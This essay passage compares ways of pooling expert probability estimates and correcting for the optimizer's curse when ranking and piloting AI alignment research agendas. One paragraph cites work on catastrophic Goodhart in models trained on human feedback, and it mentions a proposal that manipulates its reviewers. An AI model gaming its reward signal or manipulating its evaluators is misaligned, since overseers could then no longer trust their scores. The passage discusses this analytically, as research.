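| Nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The system receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six (product) | 18.7% |

The essay uses a method from Sandberg and colleagues to allow for disagreement about each step. They applied it to the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, for which published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million. They collected the published values for each of the seven factors in the calculation, drew one value per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to produce what they called synthetic point estimates. These spread more widely than the original estimates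 because the method can combine pessimistic values for different factors even if no single author held both views. Their lower tail covers more than 30 orders of magnitude, and 30% of them are below one civilisation.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* simulated the risk 5,000 times, each time drawing one survey answer per step. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across all the simulations. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks is about 9.7%.

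The essay says the figure is low because a high answer cannot make up for a low one when probabilities multiply. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves it there. This is true, but it explains only part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The average answers in the table are also geometric means of odds, so the same rule gives 18.7% when the essay averages each step before multiplying, and 1.6% when it multiplies first and then averages the products. With independent draws, the arithmetic mean avoids this problem, giving about 9.7% in either order.

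### Why a bettor wants the arithmetic mean

Several readers objected that 1.6% was not a probability anyone should bet on, and the essay's own distribution supports them. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

The essay replies that means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. It repeats Scott Alexander's example in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but finding none would be unsurprising. The example works because the question is whether any civilisations exist, and their average number is a poor guide to that. But a catastrophe risk is already a probability, so its mean is what someone betting on the catastrophe needs.

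Sandberg and colleagues also take the arithmetic mean of probabilities. When the expected number of civilisations is N, the chance that the galaxy is empty is about e⁻ᴺ, and they average this chance over the distribution of N. The result can be very different from the chance calculated at the average N, because the chance is close to 1 for small N and close to zero for large N. In their nine-factor example, for a galaxy of 100 billion stars, using the average of each factor gives 100 expected civilisations and a chance of emptiness of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while averaging over the uncertainty gives 21%. The corresponding figure for the survey is the plain average of the simulated risks, 9.7%.

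Even 9.7% may be too low as a summary of what the respondents believed, because it depends on randomly mixing their answers. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging the products gives about 17.3%. (The geometric mean of odds for the same products is 2.3%.) Respondents who gave a high probability for one step evidently tended to give high probabilities for others, and random mixing removes that correlation.

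For an alignment agenda, the same mixing can remove most of an optimist's contribution. If an agenda has four steps, and an optimist gives each step an 80% chance while a sceptic gives each 10%, their overall estimates are 41% and 0.01%, with an arithmetic mean of 20%. Drawing each step's estimate at random from one of the two experts gives a mean of only 4.1%. That would be correct if being wrong about one step made the optimist no more likely to be wrong about the others. But if the two disagree because they have different views of how neural networks work, one of them is probably right about most of the steps. A funder should therefore ask each expert about the whole chain, then combine their overall estimates.

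### What forecasting records can show

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds mostly cite its record. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean and 0.121 for the median. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. These scores come from weighting recent forecasts more heavily. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130 and the arithmetic mean 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of average. The geometric mean also beat the arithmetic mean and the median in a tournament with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions.

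This evidence is useful for ordinary forecasting questions but weak for speculative agendas, because the Metaculus comparison recorded forecasts only in whole percentages from 1% to 99%. It could not have included the estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% given by two of the four experts. The two averages usually differ by less than 3 percentage points when all forecasts are between 10% and 90%, and they differ most in the range that the data leave out.

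The result may also partly reflect the Metaculus forecasters' tendency to overestimate the chance of a "yes" answer, which improves the score of any rule that produces lower numbers. In the same comparison, the inconsistent geometric mean of probabilities did slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, but not when someone repeated the test on later data. Nobody knows whether people who estimate the success of alignment agendas are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

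A more direct test would need a record of how finished agendas turned out. Among 50 agendas with estimates like the panel's 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the arithmetic mean implies about four successes and the geometric mean about 0.2. If the arithmetic mean were right and the agendas were independent, there would be only a 2% chance of no successes. The arithmetic mean would have the better Brier score if more than about 4% of such agendas succeeded. Fifty finished agendas could therefore settle much of the argument, but no such record exists, and many agendas have deadlines that fall after the funding decision.

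Some forecasters also "extremise" the pooled estimate by raising the odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. This corrects for forecasters who are each too cautious because they have only part of the evidence. In the geopolitical tournament, an extremised geometric mean did best. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score (which heavily penalises confident mistakes) worse. The same power would turn the four experts' pooled estimate of 0.45% into about 1 in 700,000, roughly 70 times lower than the most pessimistic expert's figure. Applying a correction tuned on everyday questions to estimates this small would be reckless.

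The scoring evidence and the betting argument are compatible. The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward a forecaster for stating the probability that the evidence supports, which is also the right probability to use in a bet. The betting argument shows that a person should use the mean of their own distribution, but it doesn't show how to form that distribution after hearing four experts, which depends on why the experts disagree.

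### When each average is defensible

The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one expert is correct and the funder thinks each is equally likely to be that expert. This is a reasonable approximation when estimates come from incompatible assumptions. For an incremental agenda, the aviation-safety view of alignment implies a 10% chance of success and the missing-idea view implies 0.01%, so a funder evenly split between them should use 5.0%. Lowering the 0.01% to one in a billion should barely change this average, because nearly all of the agenda's expected value comes from the possibility that the aviation-safety view is correct.

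The geometric mean of odds is instead appropriate when all the experts have considered the same arguments and each one's log-odds differ from the best estimate by a random error that averages zero. Taking this mean averages their log-odds, which cancels much of the error. Random error could plausibly explain why one expert says 0.3% and another says 0.6%. It is a much less plausible explanation for a panel that runs from 0.01% to 30%, since errors that large would mean the experts knew very little.

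The geometric mean of odds also does better than the arithmetic mean when the low estimate comes from someone with inside knowledge. An outsider might give an agenda a 10% chance of success because they know little about it, while a researcher who has just found a serious flaw gives it 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds is then 1.0%, and it falls to 0.33% if the researcher says 0.01%. The arithmetic mean stays at about 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects the strength of the researcher's evidence.

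The main theoretical attraction of the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether the funder pools the experts' estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose an experiment multiplies every expert's odds of success by ten. The geometric method gives 4.4% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 7.8% gives 46%, but averaging the four updated estimates gives only 23%.

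This objection can be answered if the funder believes that one of the experts is right. The optimist expected success and so gave an encouraging result a higher probability than the others did, which justifies giving the optimist more weight once that result arrives. Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities) raises that weight from 25% to 54%. The weighted average of the updated estimates is then 46%, which matches the result of updating the pooled figure. The inconsistency comes from keeping the weights equal after some experts have predicted better than others. The geometric mean of odds avoids it, but only because it never adjusts for whose predictions were better.

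No average works in every case. In one example from the debate, two experts and a dealer are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Each expert looks only at their own card and privately reports a 50% chance that the dealer wins. An expert holding the king would have said 0%, so the dealer must have it and is certain to win, but both averages return 50%. Experts on an agenda can also have separate pieces of evidence that imply more together than either does alone, and a funder can discover this only by asking for their reasons.

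Very low estimates may also leave out the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. If a funder applies the correction by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg to all four experts, assuming as before a 10% chance that each argument is flawed and a 5% chance of success if it is, the geometric mean of odds rises from 0.45% to 2.0%, while the arithmetic mean falls slightly, from 7.8% to 7.5%. Much of the gap between the two averages may therefore reflect how many of the experts allowed for their own mistakes.

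A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts say. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% but left the rest unchanged, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%. The funder's choice of replacement value can change an agenda's pooled estimate tenfold. If the most pessimistic of the four experts says 0%, replacing that answer with 1% gives a geometric mean of 1.4%, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 0.14%.

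### One optimist on the panel

In the original panel of four, the expert at 30% supplies 96% of the arithmetic mean. The agenda ranks well ahead of A with that expert included, but removing them cuts the mean to 0.37% and puts the agenda far behind. To put it level with A, that expert would need to estimate only 9% under the arithmetic mean, but 99.8% under the geometric mean of odds. The three sceptics therefore decide the ranking in practice when the geometric mean is used.

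Adding more sceptics reduces the optimist's influence only slowly. If the additional experts also average 0.37%, the agenda stays ahead of A until there are 13 sceptics to the one optimist. A funder who consults five or six people about each agenda, always including its director, will therefore rank many speculative agendas by their directors' estimates.

Sandberg and colleagues used a bootstrap to check whether a few extreme estimates were producing their 30% chance of an empty galaxy. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each. Their interval was 27% to 52%, so the conclusion did not depend on a few outliers. The panel of four fails the same kind of check. The optimist is missing from 32% of new samples of four, and the mean is then at most 1%. In the other 68% the mean is at least 7.5%, so the agenda's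 rank depends entirely on whether the optimist is in the sample.

Trimming removes this dependence by discarding the highest and lowest answers. For the panel of four, it leaves 0.1% and 1%, which lowers the arithmetic mean from 7.8% to 0.55% and the geometric mean of odds from 0.45% to 0.32%. Trimming drops one answer from each end, but the lowest answer contributed almost nothing to the arithmetic mean, so the main effect for a speculative agenda is to remove the upper tail.

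Trimming extreme answers can raise the geometric mean. In the survey essay, dropping the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question raised the headline risk from 1.6% to about 7%. The original figure was low mostly because of a few very low answers.

Trimming makes sense when extreme answers are likely to be mistakes. About a third of the survey's respondents, for example, entered percentages in the wrong format, which can change an answer a hundredfold. A funder with four experts can ask the optimist whether they meant 30%. If they did, discarding the answer gives no weight to the only expert who is optimistic about the agenda.

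Weighting is more transparent than trimming. If the three sceptics share the remaining weight equally, the agenda overtakes A once the optimist's weight exceeds about 7%. For the director and the critic, who estimate 10% and 0.01%, the director's weight must be about 25%. The funder can then use the experts' arguments and past predictions to judge whether there is at least a 7% chance that the optimist is right and the other three are wrong.

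## Estimation error and the selection of the top-ranked agenda

A funder who estimates success probabilities for 30 agendas and picks the highest should expect that estimate to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. An agenda is more likely to rank first if its probability was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It matters most when some estimates are much less reliable than others, and those for speculative agendas are usually the less reliable ones.

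### How far the highest estimate overshoots

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These results come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), which fixed an error in the original simulation. The 2006 paper gave overestimates of 0.22 and 0.00 for the same cases, so the overestimate shrinks much more slowly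 than that paper reported.

Errors in success probabilities are easier to express as factors. Suppose 30 agendas all have the same true success probability p, and the errors in ln p have a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate is then about two standard deviations too high on average, which is a factor of about 60. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the factor is less than 3.

The funder may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that a choice can be sound even when the naive estimate of its value is too high. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the agenda with the highest one is still the best bet. The post gives the example of a plan with several decision points. A planner who assumes the better-looking option at each point, and accepts its estimated payoff without correction, will overvalue the whole plan. In the same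 way, the estimate for an agenda that leaves several choices of method for later can be inflated before anyone compares it with other agendas.

The problem remains when people compare options without explicit numbers. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons of funding opportunities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

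### Estimates of unequal reliability

The ranking itself goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator who ranked 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects all came from the same normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation 100. The estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative charity came first 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities and funding the top grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives.

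A formula from Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, explains the gap. If the true values have a standard deviation of σ₀ around zero and the errors have a standard deviation of σₑ, then

expected true value of the top-ranked option = M × σ₀² ÷ √(σ₀² + σₑ²)

where M is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options, about 1.74 for 15. The top grounded charity therefore saves about 155 lives on average and the top speculative one about 78. Their estimates average 194 and 388, so the charity that looks twice as good is half as good.

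The average error does not appear in the formula. If every evaluator is too optimistic by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. An error that all agendas share, such as a wrong belief about when dangerous AI will arrive, is fairly harmless for the same reason. But optimism specific to speculative agendas does change the ranking.

### Correcting an estimate on the log scale

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which in this case is a distribution of success probabilities for agendas of the same kind before anyone examines this one. Suppose p has a lognormal prior with median m₀ and spread σ₀, and the evaluator's estimate is m, with a normally distributed error of spread σₑ in its logarithm. The correction then has four steps:

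1. weight on the estimate: w = σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + σₑ²)
2. corrected median = m₀ × (m ÷ m₀)ʷ
3. corrected variance of ln p = (1 − w) × σ₀²
4. corrected mean = corrected median × exp(corrected variance ÷ 2)

The first three steps apply a standard result for normal distributions to the logarithms. The fourth converts a lognormal median into a mean. In the table, the prior has a median of 1% and a σ of 1, and two agendas each have an estimate of 10%.

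| | Error σ of 0.5 | Error σ of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the estimate | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
| Corrected median | 1% × 10^0.8 = 6.3% | 1% × 10^0.2 = 1.6% |
| Corrected variance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Multiplier | exp(0.1) = 1.11 | exp(0.4) = 1.49 |
| Corrected mean | 7.0% | 2.4% |

The corrected mean always lies between the estimate and the prior mean of 1.65%, which is what the funder would have assigned without any estimate. More noise moves it closer to the prior mean, so the noisier agenda ends up only slightly above 1.65%. Even if its estimate were 100%, its corrected mean would be only 3.7%.

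The weights are also 0.8 and 0.2 in titotal's simulation, where the errors are again half and twice as widely spread as the true values. After the correction, a grounded charity came first 90% of the time, and the evaluator picked the better of the two leading charities in about 75% of runs, up from about 30%.

The funder may not know which estimates are noisy. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which argues that extreme performance can be a sign of unreliability. The commenter worries that this applies when donors compare AI safety research with cash transfers. With the prior above, suppose that half of all estimates have an error σ of 0.5 and half have a σ of 2, and the funder can't tell them apart. Estimates of 10% and 60% then have the same corrected mean, 3.7%. The 60% estimate would justify a higher mean if it were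 reliable, but it is much more likely to have come from a noisy method.

### Two readings of a wide range

A wide range around an estimate can describe what p might be or how far off the estimate might be. The two readings have opposite effects on an agenda near the top of a list. Of the two agendas with estimates of 10%, the one with a σ of 2 ranks first if σ describes the spread of p around a fixed median, with a mean of 27% (counting values above 100% as 100%) against 11% for the other. If σ describes noise in the estimate, the same agenda ranks second, with 2.4% against 7.0%.

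The same happens with the ranges for agendas A and B, using the same prior for both.

| | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|
| The range describes p | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| The range describes noise in the estimate | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Correcting for noise doesn't always lower an estimate. B's stated median of 0.32% is below the prior's median, so the correction raises it, but B's corrected mean is still only 1.2%. Using a range of errors directly as a distribution for p assumes an infinitely wide prior, under which every order of magnitude is equally likely. If the ranges describe noise and the prior's median is 1%, B leads A only if the prior's 90% range spans nearly eight orders of magnitude.

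Which reading applies depends on what went into the range. If the backer has already considered how often comparable agendas succeed, the range describes p and needs no further correction. If the range describes only how reliable the calculation is, the funder still has to combine it with a prior. The funder can ask the backer whether a list of comparable agendas and their results would change the range. If the backer says yes, the range probably leaves out the base rate.

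A range for p should also come with the facts that would make p high or low, such as whether neural networks are tractable to explain. Pearl requires this kind of contingency. An analyst who can say only "1%, give or take a factor of 30" has probably described noise. Correcting that estimate with the prior above lowers the mean from the earlier 8.5% to 1.5%.

Evaluators can count the same uncertainty twice. They might correct the noisier agenda's median to 1.6% and then apply 7.4, the multiplier for the original σ of 2, which gives almost 12%, more than the estimate they started with. The right multiplier is 1.49, because combining the estimate with the prior has already narrowed the range. Evaluators can also discount too much, by correcting a distribution that already includes the base rate. titotal warns of a similar problem at the charity evaluator GiveWell, which already multiplies the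 estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because they rest mostly on one experiment. Adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would partly repeat that adjustment.

### Karnofsky's case against rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky used the same mathematics to argue that donors should discount poorly grounded estimates. He objects to multiplying several guesses together and ranking charities by the result, because this doesn't reward charities for better evidence and gives them a reason to hide details that might lower their estimates.

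One of his examples is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula lowers the first restaurant's score to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

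Karnofsky also criticises donors who multiply a rough estimate by an arbitrary factor such as 10% to be safe. The right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far the estimate is from the prior. In the worked example, the discount is 30% for one agenda and 76% for the other, so a uniform discount would wrongly rank them as equal. Evidence from unrelated lines of analysis reduces the discount. Four independent estimates of 10%, each with an error σ of 2, give a mean of 4.1%, and sixteen would be needed to match the 7.0% of the better-grounded agenda.

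In a comment on the post, Karnofsky complained that *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord and colleagues, used one of the approaches he opposes. Ord replied that its method was consistent with Bayesian probability but used a prior that was neither normal nor lognormal. The two approaches nearly agree when applied to the critic's estimate of 0.01% for B. Allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed gave 0.51%, and correcting the estimate towards the prior, with an error σ of 2, gives 0.59%. Applying both would count the chance of a mistake twice.

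Karnofsky wants evaluators to weigh an uncertain estimate against their other evidence, not simply lower every uncertain probability. His later essay *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) compares two bets that each pay $100. One depends on a fair coin, and the other on whether a little-known business goes public, to which the bettor cautiously assigns 50%. He would give the second estimate less weight, even if the 50% already includes some adjustment, because it comes from one shaky model and the bettor has other evidence, such as their own record as an investor. This is consistent with the rule that only the mean matters for a single bet, because that rule applies to a probability that already takes everything the bettor knows into account. Karnofsky doubts that people can produce such a probability by asking themselves at what odds they would bet.

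That essay uses medians because Karnofsky found that very heavy-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. This limits its relevance to ranking by expected value, since the case for B depends on the difference between the mean and the median. He also accepts that a charity with a very small estimated chance of success can deserve funding once a donor knows the people and the subject well enough to reduce the uncertainty.

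### Choosing the prior

BeerAdvocate can use the average rating of its beers as a prior, but there is no record of finished alignment agendas from which to calculate one. The choice of prior can matter a great deal, as the corrected means for the two agendas with estimates of 10% show.

| Prior median | Prior σ | Error σ of 0.5 | Error σ of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1 | 7.0% | 2.4% |
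| 1% | 2 | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Lowering the prior's median from 1% to 0.1% cuts the better-grounded agenda's mean by just over a third and the noisier one's by five sixths. The prior's spread matters just as much. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's post, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that only 5% of charities do better. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, but for about $260 if they span only one.

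Part of the difficulty is deciding which agendas belong in the prior. Karnofsky asks whether a deworming charity belongs with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. A new kind of alignment research might belong with earlier alignment agendas, attempts to prove difficult theorems or new methods in machine learning, and it may not closely resemble any of them. If the ranges for A and B describe noise and both have a prior median of 1%, A ranks higher, at 2.1% compared with 1.2% for B. B would equal A if its own reference class had a median of about 2%, which nobody can rule out.

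Karnofsky replies that people always know something about how often ambitious projects work, so a vague prior does not justify taking a rough estimate literally. He adds that a sufficiently noisy estimate ends up close to the average for its class, whatever that average is. A funder can therefore conclude that an agenda is probably not exceptional without knowing how good a typical agenda is. This helps with ranking agendas only if they share a reference class.

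A high estimate needs less of a discount if the prior has a thicker tail. In his comments, Ord noted that the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries is not exactly lognormal, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Liu and Chamberlain report heavy-tailed results in collections of 6,700 e-commerce experiments and 432 marketing experiments. Suppose the logarithm of p has the same median and σ as in the worked example but follows a double-exponential distribution, whose tails thin out more slowly than a normal curve's. An estimate of 50% with an error σ of 0.5 then has a corrected mean of about 40% instead of 25%. With an error σ of 2, the corrected mean is 4.7% instead of 3.3%. The thicker tail mainly raises the corrected mean for agendas with good evidence, which supports Karnofsky's claim that his argument doesn't depend on a normal prior.

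A funder can measure some of the error by asking evaluators to estimate each agenda twice with different methods, as Sempere did for grants. If the errors are independent, the error variance is half the variance of the difference between the two log estimates. Subtracting it from the variance of the log estimates across all agendas gives the variance of the true log values. For example, if the log estimates have a variance of 5 and the error variance is 4, the prior's σ is 1 and each estimate should get a weight of 0.2. This method probably underestimates the error, because the same person's blind spots affect both estimates.

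### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors and a normal prior on the log scale, every estimate of the same quality gets the same weight, but that is wrong if a few estimates contain enormous errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, analyses this case, treating a score as the sum of a true value and an independent error. If large errors are rarer than under an exponential distribution, choosing options with ever higher scores keeps raising the expected true value. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average of all options, because an extreme score is almost always due to a huge error. "Catastrophic" means only that choosing by score achieves nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to AI models trained on human feedback,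 and finds that penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour doesn't solve the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed. Estimates of p can't exceed 100%, so a funder never reaches the theoretical limit, but the highest estimates may still deserve less weight than moderate ones, and searching a longer list for an even higher estimate may do no good. The assumption that errors are independent of true value is doubtful. One commenter objected that the errors caused by a proposal clever enough to manipulate its reviewers would not resemble random noise, and an unusually persuasive agenda director could cause a milder version of this problem.

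## When the spread matters beyond the mean

A funder can rank agendas by the mean of the success probability p alone only when making a single grant without first learning more about p. The spread also matters if the funder can learn more about p before committing, or if many projects share the same unknown p. Both effects appear when agenda B, whose p has a log-uniform distribution between 0.01% and 10%, is compared with an agenda whose p is known to equal B's mean of 1.45%.

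### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a pilot project would reveal B's success probability exactly, immediately and for free. The funder would then back B if its p turned out to be above A's mean of 2.52%, and A otherwise. Under the log-uniform distribution there is a 20% chance that p is above 2.52%, and it averages 5.43% in those cases. The expected chance of success is therefore

0.20 × 5.43% + 0.80 × 2.52% ≈ 3.10%

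compared with 2.52% for funding A without a pilot. A pilot of the agenda with a known 1.45% chance would add nothing, because no result could put it ahead of A.

The cases in which B is a poor bet don't affect this figure. If B were hopeless whenever its p is now below 2.52%, its mean would fall from 1.45% to 1.08%, but piloting it first would still give 3.10%. But the upper tail matters a great deal. With the lognormal capped at 100%, B's mean is 2.43% and piloting it first gives 4.2%. People who disagree about the shape of B's distribution, and so about whether it deserves a full grant, can still agree that a free pilot is a good idea.

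Real pilots cost money, take time and sometimes give misleading results. The table assumes that the chance of success is proportional to the money left after the pilot, and that each month of waiting cuts that chance by 2%. A misleading pilot is wrong, at the stated frequency, about whether B is better than A.

| Pilot of B, with A as the fallback | Expected chance of success |
|---|---|
| Free, immediate and exact | 3.10% |
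| Wrong 10% of the time | 2.88% |
| Uses 10% of the budget | 2.79% |
| Takes 6 months | 2.75% |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 2.65% |
| Uses 10% of the budget and takes 6 months | 2.47% |
| Takes 12 months | 2.43% |
| No pilot: fund A | 2.52% |

If only one factor changes, the pilot stops being worthwhile when it uses more than 19% of the budget, takes more than about 10 months, or is wrong more than 26% of the time. The error limit is this low because B is worse than A in 80% of cases, which creates many chances for false positives. If the pilot is wrong 10% of the time, 31% of its favourable results are mistaken. The philosopher Fischer (2026) argues in *Scientific Promise* that whether an experiment is worth pursuing depends on virtues such as a clear signal and a simple design. By that standard, a pilot that ends with "promising, more work needed" has very little value.

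The funder can avoid much of the loss from delay by starting A straight away and running the pilot alongside it. Work then starts late only in the 20% of cases where the funder switches to B. On this plan, a 12-month pilot gives 2.87%, ignoring the pilot's cost and the money already spent on A.

### Which agenda to test first

A funder who can pilot several agendas has to choose the order in which to pilot them. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a general version of this problem. In it, Pandora has a set of closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She can open them one at a time, paying a fee for each, and when she stops she keeps only the best reward she has found.

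Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z, which is the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening takes no time, z is the solution of

fee = average of max(reward − z, 0)

She should open boxes in descending order of z and stop once she finds a reward larger than the z of every unopened box. Rewards below z contribute nothing to the average, so a box's rank depends only on its upper tail. Spreading out a box's rewards without changing their mean never lowers z and usually raises it.

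His example is a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The example shows that the best order can be surprising, but the gain is under 1%, so it doesn't show that the order matters much.

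Suppose that piloting A or B uses resources worth 0.1 percentage points of success probability and reveals that agenda's p. B's reservation price is then 6.5% and A's is 4.4%, so the funder should pilot B first even though its mean is little more than half of A's. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case by noting that a searcher who opens the better-looking box first will open the other one next whatever she finds. Here, a funder who starts with A would go on to pilot B 99% of the time, because A's p is very unlikely to exceed 6.5%.

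Weitzman assumes that Pandora can't take a box without opening it, but a funder can back A without a pilot. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this assumption and finds that the best order for opening boxes can change. In one of her examples, a student can visit two schools before choosing one. School X is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, and school Y is worth 0 or 3. If students may enrol only at schools they have visited, it is best to visit X first. If they may enrol without visiting, it is best to visit Y first, because if Y turns out to be worth 0, the student can enrol at X without visiting it.

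For A and B, her approach still pilots B first. If the pilot puts B's p below about 1.6% (a 74% chance), the funder should back A without piloting it. If p is between 1.6% and 4.4% (a 14% chance), the funder should pilot A too. If p is above 4.4%, the funder should back B. This plan gives about a 3.0% chance of success after paying for the pilots, compared with 2.9% for piloting A first.

This doesn't justify funding an entire speculative agenda before a modest one. When every box contains either the same prize or nothing, Weitzman's rule reduces to opening the box with the highest probability of success per dollar. A funder who runs complete agendas one after another, with equal costs and equally valuable successes, should therefore start with A. B should go first only if the funder can learn about p cheaply before funding the whole agenda, or if B's success would be worth more.

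### Stopping a project that is under way

A separate pilot is unnecessary if the early part of the project can do the same job. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding this out within 6 to 12 months. He doesn't give a number. Suppose the chance is 50%, all such failures show up at 12 months, and the full programme would take three years at a constant rate of spending. With his 10% chance of success, the funder has a 45% chance of being able to stop after a year. Expected spending is then 70% of the full budget, and the chance of success is still 10%. If no failure shows up by the end of the first year, the chance of success rises to 18%.

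Early evidence of failure saves money only if the funder would stop the grant in response, so it adds no value to a three-year grant with no review. The funder and the director should also agree in advance on what would count as failure, such as having no full explanation of even one simple trained network by a certain date, because a director who has spent a year on a project can nearly always point to some progress.

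Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, calculated how much the option to stop a project partway lowers the expected benefit needed to justify starting it. In their model, a project produces its benefit only when it is complete, and each stage costs money and reveals more about what that benefit will be. The benefit follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. If the benefit is certain, it has to cover the remaining cost. If its standard deviation equals the remaining cost, the expected benefit needs to cover only 30% of that cost. Once the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the project is worth starting even if the expected benefit is zero. They compare this to a seismic test before drilling for oil, which only provides information but can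 be worth buying even when the well is expected to lose money.

The model overvalues research whose uncertainty doesn't shrink steadily. If an agenda depends on one missing idea, the first 80% of the budget might pay for work that gives almost no evidence about whether anyone will have that idea. The option to stop is then worth much less, however wide the distribution over p is.

A lack of progress is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the approach is wrong or that the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can't tell which. Each approach is independently either sound or flawed, but all the sound approaches succeed faster if the problem is easy. If the solver knew the difficulty, they would never return to an approach they had abandoned. When they don't know it, they do best by alternating between trying new approaches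 and going back to old ones, and by putting more effort into existing approaches before starting a new one.

When one approach fails, the estimated chance of success for the others should fall too, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach has an 80% chance of success if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. Any approach then has a 22.5% chance of success in its first year. If one approach fails for a year, its chance for the next year falls to 8%, and the chance for an untried approach falls to 18.5%. Similarly, a year without success at ARC would slightly lower the estimate for ambitious mechanistic interpretability, because both depend on neural networks being tractable to explain. A funder should make that adjustment before moving money from ARC to interpretability.

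### Projects that share an unknown probability

When a decision depends on more than one outcome, the spread of p can matter even if nobody learns anything. Suppose two friends are deciding whether to meet. Each has the same probability p of carrying an infection, independently given p. Meeting is worth −3 if exactly one of them is infected and passes it on, and +1 otherwise. Staying at home is worth 0.

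If p is almost certainly close to 50% (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 20), there is a 49% chance that exactly one friend is infected, and meeting is worth −0.95 on average. If p is probably close to 0% or 100% (both parameters equal to 0.1), its mean is still 50%, but the friends are probably both healthy or both infected. The chance that exactly one is infected is only 8%, and meeting is worth +0.67 on average, so the right decision reverses.

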